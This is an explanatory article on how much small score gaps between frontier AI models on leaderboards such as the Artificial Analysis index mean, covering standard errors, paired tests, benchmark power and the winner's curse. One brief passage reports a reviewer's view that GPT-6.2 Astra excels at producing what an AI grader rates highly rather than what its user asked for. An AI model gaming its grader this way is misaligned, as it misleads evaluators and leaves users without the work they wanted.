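# AI leaderboards: judging whether a small lead between frontier models means anything

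## What a leaderboard score is and how close the leaders are

An AI leaderboard is a public list that ranks AI models, either by their scores on standard tests or by the votes of people who compare their answers. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that take text instructions and respond with text, computer code, or commands that other software carries out. Leaderboards are updated after each major release, and the top models are often one or two points apart on a scale of 100. How much such a small lead means depends on how the people who run the leaderboard produce the scores.

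### From a task to a rank

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each a question to answer or a job to do, with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Terminal-Bench-Science, which Stanford University researchers developed with scientists from other institutions, has 70 tasks drawn from real research work. In each task, the model has to carry out a scientific analysis by typing commands into a computer terminal. Each task has its own set of automatic tests, and an attempt that fails any of them gets no credit, even if the analysis is nearly complete.

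A model's mean score is its average over all the tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that tests AI models, ran Terminal-Bench-Science in October 2026. It gave each model three attempts at each task, or 210 attempts in all, and the mean score was the share of attempts that passed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, a gap of four percentage points, or about eight attempts.

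A language model on its own only produces text. To run a command or open a file, it needs a harness, which is the software around the model in a test. The harness supplies the prompts that describe the job and the tools the model may call, manages memory, and limits the number of steps. The score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. For Terminal-Bench-Science, the company uses a harness named mini-swe-agent and stops the model after 1,000 steps. For several other benchmarks, it uses its own harness, Stirrup.

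A score also applies only to a particular effort setting, which fixes how much computation a model may spend on reasoning before it answers. Developers offer the same model at several settings, such as low, high and max, and the setting can affect the score more than the choice of model does. On the company's own index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at max, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. Its score at low effort was just below that of Claude Haiku 5.5 at max (36), a model that Anthropic recommends for the simplest high-volume work. A careful leaderboard therefore lists each model with its setting, as in "Claude Opus 5.5 (max)".

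No single benchmark covers everything people do with these models, so many leaderboards rank them by a composite index, which combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number, usually a weighted average. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark with a weight of 15% in the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% and GPT-6 Astra 42%. That lead of four percentage points adds 0.6 points to the gap between their index scores. Artificial Analysis then ranks the models by index score. The ranks don't show the size of the gaps, so a model is "number one" whether it leads by a tenth of a point or by ten points.

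### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced earlier versions of its Intelligence Index with version 5, which uses a different mix of tests. It combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The weights, task counts and repeats below come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and the best scores come from the launch announcement. Besides Anthropic and OpenAI, three developers have models among the leaders: Google (Gemini 4 Argon), Meta (Muse Wonder Full) and the Chinese company Moonshot AI (Kimi K3.1 Pro).

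| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight | Tasks | Attempts per task | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office projects with many source files | 15% | 91 | 1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, rating of 1812 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 5% | 657 | 1 | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | 100 | 5 | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
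| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 132 | 3 | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software and system jobs in a terminal | 10% | 66 | 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific analysis in a terminal | 15% | 70 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics problems | 10% | 40 | 5 | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions in 42 subjects | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 points |
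| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level exam questions | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

The nine benchmarks are scored in different ways. The two terminal benchmarks, the physics problems and the exam questions are pass or fail. GDP.pdf counts an answer only if it meets every criterion for its task. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for the objectives a model completes, but no credit if the model breaks a rule it was supposed to follow. AA-Omniscience counts twice in the index, with a 10% weight for the share of correct answers and a 5% weight for how rarely the model makes something up. Another language model does at least part of the grading on five of the nine benchmarks, which together carry 60% of the weight.

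AA-Briefcase results are Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess in which a competitor gains points by winning head-to-head comparisons. To include a rating in the index average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 becomes 0.656, which adds 9.8 points to the index at a weight of 15%. A 100-point lead in the rating therefore becomes a lead of 0.75 points in the index.

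A benchmark's weight isn't proportional to its number of tasks, so some tasks count far more than others. Each of the 40 physics problems is worth a quarter of an index point. If one model solves four of them on every attempt and its rival never does, those four problems alone create a gap of one index point. A model would have to answer 300 more questions correctly to gain one point from the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience.

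### The leaders at launch and since

At launch the leading scores stood as follows.

| Model | Developer | Index score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | 8 |

Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, so two more of their models also ranked above Gemini 4 Argon, which came sixth. The headline scores are rounded to whole numbers, so models listed at 58 and 57 could be anywhere from a hundredth of a point to almost two points apart before rounding. Rounding may also explain why the announcement describes GPT-6.1 Sol as "within 4 points" of the leader when the published scores differ by three.

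This order lasted a day. Google released a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October, according to LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which collects other organisations' scores and lists the model at 59.4. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, put the Artificial Analysis index first in its own results table, with 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. Rankings from 27 and 29 October can therefore have different leaders and both be correct.

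Anthropic took first place back in November with Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts it at 65, first of 74 models, at a cost of $26.54 per task. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had entered in second place, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That puts it at about 62, against 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 59 for Claude Opus 5.5. A day later, Artificial Analysis announced another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, which scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon. So in mid-November the leader was about three points ahead, and the closest scores were now among the models behind it.

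Two of these scores had changed although the model names had not. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 58 at launch to 59 on 17 November, and Gemini 4 Carbon went from 59 to 60. Artificial Analysis now labels the index v5.0.1, with the same nine benchmarks and weights. Both scores rose by one point, so the two models stayed in the same order, but one point was also the size of Claude Opus 5.5's lead when it launched in first place.

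Other rankings are as close. On the Vals Index, a separate composite that Google DeepMind also cites, Gemini 4 Carbon had 70.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 had 70.2%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best models from four companies were within 25 rating points of one another in March 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes. Arena ranks the models in a different order, though. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Arena had Gemini 4 Carbon first overall and Claude Fable 5.2 eighth in the last week of November.

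### Who acts on the rankings

Software developers and corporate buyers follow the Artificial Analysis rankings closely, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, and AI companies have long quoted benchmark scores in their marketing. For buyers, the practical question is usually price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* described a debate among businesses over whether a better score is worth the higher price. On an Artificial Analysis index for strategy and operations work, Claude Fable 5 led the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by 12 points and cost more than 100 times as much per task. Buyers faced the same choice at the top of the list when version 5 launched, where GPT-6.1 Sol scored within a few points of Claude Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost.

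Investors see the rankings too. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. included an earlier change of leader in its market updates (*Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* treated a run of benchmark leads as good news for Anthropic's coming stock market listing.

Researchers tend to draw more limited conclusions from the score. Raschka (2026) shows the Artificial Analysis index beside each design in his online gallery of model designs, as a broad check on a release. He warns that readers cannot tell from a difference in score which design choice caused it, since training data, tools and reasoning settings all affect the result. He also dates every copy of the scores, because Artificial Analysis revises both what the index includes and the results of individual models.

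People seem to treat a one-point lead as a win at the top of a leaderboard and as a tie further down. When Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on an earlier version of the index, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* presented it as the most capable model available, although the same article concluded that no model could pull away from the others. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported the arrival of Claude Fable 5.2 as a change of leader at the frontier. Further down the list, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was astonished that Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model, came one point behind two models many times its size, and he took this as evidence that it had practically caught up.

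The two readings cannot both be right about the same point on the same scale. To choose between them, a reader has to find out whether the gap is real, whether the index measures what they need, and whether developers have optimised their models for the tests.

Here, a gap between two models counts as real if they would finish in the same order on a new set of similar tasks under equal conditions. A lead that comes from a handful of physics problems, or from a higher effort setting, might disappear in such a retest.

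Even a lead that survives may be of little use to a particular reader. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major releases, expects no appreciable advantage from Claude Fable 5.2 over Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, despite a gap of about six index points. He recommends the stronger model for difficult, complex or long tasks (*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). He also reports that user feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra, the model in second place, was mostly negative because it often misjudges what the user wanted, even though it solves extremely hard problems (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). These are one reviewer's impressions and a collection of user reactions, not a controlled comparison, but a buyer would notice such misjudgments within a day.

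Developers know how to optimise models for the tests, and may be doing so. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to build meaningful benchmarks. Artificial Analysis has made optimising for the tests harder by moving 60% of the index to benchmarks with private tasks or answers. Mowshowitz nevertheless finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what its user asked for.

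## How much of a gap could be chance

If two equally good models take the same test, one of them will usually score higher. The test may happen to include more tasks that suit that model, or the model may get lucky on that run. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error, either in one model's mean score or in the gap between two models. A gap about as large as its standard error is weak evidence that one model is better, while a gap of two or more standard errors is fairly strong evidence.

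### The standard error of a pass rate

Suppose a model would pass a share p of all tasks of a certain kind, and a benchmark contains n such tasks, picked independently of one another. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the average result is p. A pass lies 1 − p above that average and happens with probability p. A failure lies p below it and happens with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

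p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent tasks add up, so the number of passes has variance np(1 − p). The mean score is the number of passes divided by n, and this division reduces the variance by a factor of n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that passes 79% of 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.79 × 0.21/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. Scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 75.4% to 82.6%.

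The bootstrap gives much the same answer without the formula. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tasks that require a model to use outside software tools, draws 1,000 tasks at random from its list, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results gives an interval of ±2.5 points around a score of 78.2%, compared with ±2.6 from the formula.

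Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, because n is under a square root. The gap between two models has a larger standard error than either score, because both scores contain chance errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). For two models near 79% on 500 tasks, this standard error is 2.6 points, so the 95% interval around the gap is about ±5 points.

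When a benchmark gives partial credit, the observed variance of the task scores replaces p(1 − p). Using the pass-or-fail formula for such a benchmark overstates the error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found this mistake in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models.

### Which tasks, and which run

Chance affects a benchmark score in two ways. Task-sampling error arises because the benchmark could have included other tasks, on which the model might have done better or worse. Run-to-run variation arises because the model picks its words partly at random, so it can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

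Miller separates the two. Let x be a model's long-run average on a task, and σ² the variance of its single attempts around that average. With n tasks and K attempts at each,

variance of the mean score = (variance of x + average σ²/K)/n

Extra attempts reduce only the σ² part, while extra tasks reduce both. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the variance of x is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6. On 500 such tasks, the standard error is 2.2 points with one attempt per task and 1.6 with four. More attempts per task can't bring it below 1.3 points, the same error as running 1,500 tasks once each.

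Counting attempts as if they were tasks is therefore a mistake. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the formula gives a standard error of 3.3 points for GPT-6 Astra's 63% when it uses all 210 attempts, and 5.8 points when it uses the 70 tasks. The right figure lies between them and depends on how often attempts at the same task agree. GPT-6 Astra's four-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on this benchmark is about the size of the standard error in a single score.

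*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of the two sources. The benchmark consists of 100 changes to large software projects, written by engineers who know those projects. Each of seven models attempted every task five times. The 95% intervals were ±0.4 to ±1.9 points for run-to-run variation alone and ±3.3 to ±5.5 points for task-sampling error. The task-sampling intervals also include the run-to-run variation that remains after five attempts. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from the choice of tasks.

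The run-to-run figures are rough because each is based on only five overall scores. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score (±0.4), but its results on individual tasks varied the most, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. If the attempts were independent, that much variation over 100 tasks should produce an interval of about ±1.5, so ±0.4 is probably too narrow.

A reader who sees a "±" on a leaderboard needs to know which kind of error it covers. Vrdoljak and colleagues give run-to-run intervals partly to allow comparison with DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, and with Terminal-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis index. These intervals show how much a score would change if someone reran the same tasks, but not how much it would change with different tasks.

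### Tasks that come in groups

The formula also requires that the tasks be independent, and in many benchmarks they are not. A reading test may have 16 questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of them wrong. The 16 questions then provide less information than 16 questions on separate passages.

Clustered standard errors account for correlation between scores on related tasks. For every pair of tasks in the same group, we multiply the two scores' distances from the mean score. We then add up the products, double the total, divide it by n², where n is the number of tasks, and add the result to the ordinary variance of the mean score. The square root is the clustered standard error. If the model tends to pass or fail related tasks together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If every group has m tasks and the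 scores within a group have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r).

Miller calculated both clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10.

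AA-Briefcase is the benchmark in the Artificial Analysis index most exposed to this problem. Its 91 office tasks belong to four scenarios, and the tasks within a scenario share source files. A model that handles one scenario's files poorly could score lower on a quarter of the benchmark. Even the clustered formula is unreliable here, because it would have to estimate the variation between scenarios from only four of them.

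### Comparing two models task by task

So far the two models' errors have counted as independent. On a leaderboard both models take the same tasks, and a hard task tends to lower both scores. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each task and then working out the standard error of those differences. The difficulty that the two models share cancels out. If r is now the correlation between the two models' task scores,

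variance of the gap = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports that the correlation between frontier models' results on popular benchmarks ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. If two models both score 79% on 500 tasks, pairing their results task by task reduces the standard error of the gap from 2.6 points to 2.2 at a correlation of 0.3, and to 1.4 at a correlation of 0.7.

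For example, the two leading models on ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 67.3% and 63.7%, a gap of 3.6 points. Their separate intervals of ±4.7 and ±5.5 give an unpaired interval of ±7.2 around the gap. Their task scores had a correlation of 0.42, and accounting for it narrows the interval to about ±5.5. Vrdoljak and colleagues used a paired bootstrap and got an interval from −1.4 to +9.7. That interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference, or with a small lead for GPT-6 Astra.

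When each task is scored as a single pass or fail, McNemar's test is a simpler way to compare the models. The test leaves out tasks that both models passed or both failed, because those tasks cannot show which model is better. Let b be the number of tasks that only model A passed and c the number that only model B passed. If the models are equally good, each of these tasks is like a fair coin flip between them. The p-value is the probability that b + c fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as b to c, in either direction. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

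*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 600 computer tasks in which the information from other AI agents is outdated or contradictory. With a limit of 40 steps per task, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 29.2% and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 27.2%. The newer model passed 40 tasks that the older one failed, and failed 28 that the older one passed. If each of those 68 tasks had been equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur 18% of the time, so the two-point lead could easily be chance.

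When Gemini 3.8 Flash had 60 steps, its lead over the older model's 40-step result grew to 3.5 points. It solved 41 tasks that the older model failed, and failed 20 that the older model solved, which gives a p-value of 0.01. An unpaired calculation on the same two scores gives a standard error of 2.6 points, too large for a 3.5-point lead to be statistically significant. The paired standard error is about half that, because the two models agreed on nearly nine tasks in ten. However, the step limits were unequal, so the difference can't be attributed to the models alone.

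On benchmarks with partial credit, a model can win many more tasks than its rival but have only a slightly higher mean score. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Qwen 3.8 Max beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 64 tasks and lost on 32. If each model were equally likely to win a task, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 500 tries. Yet Qwen's mean score was only one point higher, with an interval from −2.2 to +3.5, because its wins were often small and its losses, though fewer, were larger. Leaderboards rank models by mean score, so the appropriate test is on the difference in means. Vrdoljak and colleagues use a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two models' names on each task, repeats this 20,000 times, and counts how often the resulting gap is as large as the real one. For Claude Opus 5.5 against GPT-6 Astra, the p-value was 0.20.

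### How many tasks a small gap needs

A benchmark can also be too small to detect a difference that exists. Its power is the probability that a real gap of a given size will produce a significant result, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Miller gives the number of tasks this takes. With V for the variance of the task-by-task differences and δ for the gap to be detected,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

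The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to 80% power. If both models attempt each pass-or-fail task once, the difference on a task is +1, −1 or 0, so V is almost exactly the share of tasks where they disagree.

If two models disagree on 20% of tasks, a benchmark needs 7.85 × 0.20/0.01², or about 15,700 tasks, to detect a gap of one percentage point between them. A three-point gap needs about 1,750. The number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a gap a third as large takes nine times as many tasks.

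No benchmark in the Artificial Analysis index has anywhere near 15,700 questions. At the same rate of disagreement, the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond could reliably detect a gap of about four points, and the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, run once each, could detect one of about 15. Detecting a gap of a given size takes fewer tasks when the models disagree less often. The two Gemini models disagreed on only 11% of the CLASHarness tasks at the 40-step limit, but a reliable test of their two-point gap would still take about 2,200 tasks, nearly four times what the benchmark has.

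Running each question several times helps when a model's answers vary between attempts. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to about 6.6, because the error from using a limited sample of questions would remain.

A result that falls short of statistical significance doesn't show that two models are equal. A benchmark of 100 tasks may simply be too small to detect a real difference between them. The confidence interval is more informative than the p-value here because it shows how large a difference is still consistent with the data.

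### Small benchmarks

The ±1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), a statistical result that averages of many independent scores approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation becomes inaccurate when there are few tasks, especially if scores are near 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) find in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that the usual method tends to produce error bars that are much too narrow on small, specialised benchmarks.

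On a benchmark of 40 tasks, a model that passes all 40 has p(1 − p) = 0, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean the model is certain never to fail. A model that passes 38 gets a 95% interval from 88% to 102%. For a model whose true pass rate is 95%, the 95% interval contains the true value only about 87% of the time, mainly because one run in eight produces a perfect score and an interval of zero width.

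The Wilson interval, one common replacement, avoids these failures. With z = 1.96, it runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²))/(1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval runs from 83.5% to 98.6% for 38 passes out of 40, and from 91% to 100% for 40 out of 40. If the true pass rate is 95%, the interval contains it about 95% of the time. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely, then updates on the observed passes and failures, performs similarly. With several hundred tasks, the choice of method hardly matters. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 77 times out of 600 at a 20-step limit. Lai and colleagues give a Wilson interval of 10.4% to 15.7% for this result, and the ordinary formula gives 10.2% to 15.5%.

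Neither method applies directly to repeated attempts, because attempts at the same task are not independent. To compare two models on a small benchmark with one attempt per task, the exact form of McNemar's test works because it uses exact coin-flip probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation. A permutation test can handle partial credit and per-task averages.

### The error in an index score

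An index score is a weighted average, so its standard error follows from those of its parts. If a benchmark has weight w, a chance error in its score changes the index by w times as much. The tasks in different benchmarks are separate, so the variances add up:

standard error of the index = √(sum of w² × SE²)

The table applies this to version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, using its published weights and task counts. The table assumes a pass rate of 50% on every benchmark, which maximizes p(1 − p). It also assumes that repeated attempts at a task always agree, so repeats add no precision.

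| Benchmark | Standard error of its score (points) | Contribution to the index error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 6.0 | 0.90 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 7.9 | 0.79 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 4.4 | 0.65 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6.2 | 0.62 |
| GDP.pdf | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 0.9 | 0.09 |
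| AA-Omniscience, avoiding made-up answers | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Squaring the contributions, adding them and taking the square root gives about 1.5 index points for one model. Four benchmarks with 308 tasks between them account for 95% of the variance. The other 4,757 tasks in the table account for only 5%, so adding more factual questions would hardly make the index more precise.

The assumptions could make this figure too high or too low. Using the best launch scores instead of 50% changes it only slightly, to between 1.4 and 1.5. The three or five attempts on the small benchmarks matter more, lowering the standard error to about 1.1 if tasks range evenly from impossible to certain, as in Miller's example. But the calculation treats the tasks within each benchmark as independent, and any grouping would raise the figure.

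The 1.5-point figure is also somewhat too low because it leaves out AA-Briefcase, whose Elo ratings have standard errors that depend on the pattern of head-to-head results rather than on a pass rate. If a Briefcase rating had a standard error of 100 points, it would contribute 0.75 index points and raise the total from 1.5 to 1.7.

For the gap between two models, the unpaired standard error would be 2.2 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between their task scores, it falls to about 1.5, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±3 points. When version 5 launched, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point, well within that range. Claude Fable 5.2's three-point lead in mid-November is borderline, and rounding alone could move it by almost a point either way. Gemini 4 Argon's eight-point deficit at launch is far too large for this kind of chance to explain. These figures apply to two models picked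 in advance, because choosing the top scorer out of many adds an upward bias.

### What recent benchmarks could separate

Published tests from 2026 distinguish models that are far apart but usually fail to distinguish the leaders. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than GPT-6 Astra on 53 tasks and worse on 41, with six ties. Their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra ahead on six. Replacing a few of those 14 tasks could have changed the overall gap considerably.

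The same 100 tasks were enough to distinguish both models from Claude Fable 5.1, which trailed them by 21 and 17 points. They were also enough to distinguish Claude Fable 5.1 from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was 6.5 points behind it (interval +1.6 to +10.5). The three lowest models were within 1.3 points of one another and could not be distinguished. Vrdoljak and colleagues advise against reading much into gaps of less than about five points between neighbouring models.

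CLASHarness has six times as many tasks, and Lai and colleagues used it to compare ten models in all 45 possible pairs. If the models were equally good, about two of those comparisons would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers allowed for this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons (the Bonferroni correction), and 21 of the 45 pairs still differed significantly. Of the 21 pairs within the leading group of seven models, only two did, and both were between models from the same company. The benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones, but it gives a buyer little reason to prefer one company's leading model to another's.

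Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierMat*, report a ranking that looks more stable. They tested models on 330 research problems in materials science and resampled the problems 10,000 times. GPT-6 Astra came first among five general-purpose models in 97% of the resamples. It scored 53.7% and its sibling GPT-6 Sol scored 51.4%, but a paired test found no significant difference between the two.

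The two results are compatible. For a two-sided 95% interval to exclude zero, the leader has to stay ahead in at least 97.5% of resamples, so a model that keeps first place in 97% falls just short. The resamples suggest that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to score higher on similar problems. They are also stronger evidence than the two models' separate intervals, since GPT-6 Astra's own interval runs from 48.9% to 58.4%. A reader who needs to choose one of the five models can reasonably choose GPT-6 Astra, but the evidence doesn't establish its lead.

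### Is a fixed benchmark a sample at all?

Calculations of task-sampling error treat the benchmark as a sample from a larger set of possible tasks. A sceptic can object that no such set exists. Nobody drew the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 at random from a list of all terminal jobs, and Artificial Analysis runs every model on all 66. If those tasks are the whole population, only run-to-run variation could produce a gap by chance.

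The objection is correct for anyone who wants to know which model does better on those 66 tasks, but very few people do. A buyer wants to know how a model will handle their own work, and a researcher wants to compare abilities. Miller therefore treats the questions as draws from an unseen "super-population", and Anthropic describes the quantity of interest as the average over all possible questions. The standard error then shows how much the score would change on another set of tasks of the same kind and difficulty.

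On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the conclusion depends on which sources of error are counted. Claude Opus 5.5 leads by 3.6 points, and combining the top two models' run-to-run intervals gives a margin of about ±2.4 points around that gap. The lead is larger than the margin, so Claude Opus 5.5 is probably better on those 100 tasks. When task-sampling error is included, the interval contains zero, so the data don't show which model would do better on 100 new tasks.

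Benchmark tasks are not a random sample. Benchmark authors choose them on purpose, often because current models fail them. Artificial Analysis formed its set of 40 physics problems by removing 30 that seven frontier models had solved on all five attempts. Removing these problems puts those seven models at a disadvantage against models that played no part in the selection. A standard error doesn't account for this bias, or for any mismatch between the tasks and a buyer's work. Both problems are further reasons to doubt a one-point lead.

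Even if the objection is entirely right, pairing doesn't reduce run-to-run variation, because one model's lucky attempts are unrelated to the other's. With Miller's evenly spread difficulties and the actual numbers of attempts, this variation alone gives the gap between two index scores a standard error of about one point, again excluding AA-Briefcase. Claude Opus 5.5's lead at launch was about that size, so a second run of the same tasks could have put GPT-6 Astra first.

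## Why the top score is usually too high

The top score on a leaderboard will be too high on average, even if every score is an unbiased estimate of a model's ability. A model picked in advance is as likely to have good luck on the test as bad luck, but the leader is picked for having the highest score, and good luck helps to make a score the highest. This overestimate is called the winner's curse.

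The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions for oil leases, where the company with the highest estimate of a field's value tended to win the lease and then find that it had paid too much. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* showed in an experiment that the curse becomes more likely and larger as the number of bidders and the uncertainty about the value increase. On a leaderboard, the corresponding factors are the number of entrants and the standard error of their scores.

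### Ten equally good models

Suppose ten models each have a true pass rate of 78% and take the same benchmark of 500 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 1.85 points. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten models score 78% or less is only about one in a thousand, so the top score is almost certain to be too high.

The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected top score is therefore 78 + 1.54 × 1.85, or 80.9%, which is about 2.9 points too high.

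In practice the errors are correlated. As in a paired comparison, the part of the error that all ten models share has no effect on which one comes first, and it averages out to zero. If r is the correlation, the models' own parts make up the remaining 1 − r of the variance, and only they contribute to the excess:

expected excess = c × SE × √(1 − r)

Here c is the expected maximum of a set of draws from a standard normal distribution, one for each model. With a correlation of 0.6, the excess falls from 2.9 points to 1.8.

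The second-placed model has usually been lucky too. The second-highest of ten draws is on average 1.00 standard deviation above the mean, so if the errors are independent, the second-placed model's score is about 1.9 points too high and the winner leads it by an average of one point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average lead is 0.6 points. Leads of this size are therefore normal among equally able models. The last-placed model's score is too low by as much as the winner's is too high.

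### More entrants, more tasks, real differences

The table gives the expected excess in percentage points for equally good models with a true rate of 78% and independent errors.

| Models | 125 tasks | 500 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the amount by which the top score is too high. Adding entrants increases that amount, though each new entrant adds less than the last, and with enough entrants even a very unlikely score will turn up. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, imagine programs that guess the results of 20 coin flips. Each program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but among 1,000 programs, the chance that at least one does is 18%.

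They also simulated a contest among 1,000 classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, each with a true accuracy of 90% on a test of 3,000 items. The expected top score was 91.7%. A newcomer with a true accuracy of about 91.1% would be significantly better than the others by the usual standard but would have only a 10% chance of reaching that score, so a lucky record can hide real progress. When the simulated classifiers had a correlation of 0.36, a value based on image-recognition models, the top score's expected excess over true accuracy fell from 1.7 points to 1.4, as the formula predicts.

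Real differences in ability also reduce the excess, because a much weaker model has little chance of winning by luck. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, calculated this for a choice among three options with noisy value estimates. If the options are equally good, the estimate for the chosen one is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the excess is still 0.54, and the choice is correct 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the excess is only 0.07. The original 2006 paper gave 0.22 for one standard deviation, so the excess shrinks more slowly than that paper suggested.

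For a rough estimate, a reader should therefore count only the models close to the top. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, the gap between two models has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so two equally good models would finish 1.2 points apart on average. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point at launch.

### Estimating the excess from the results

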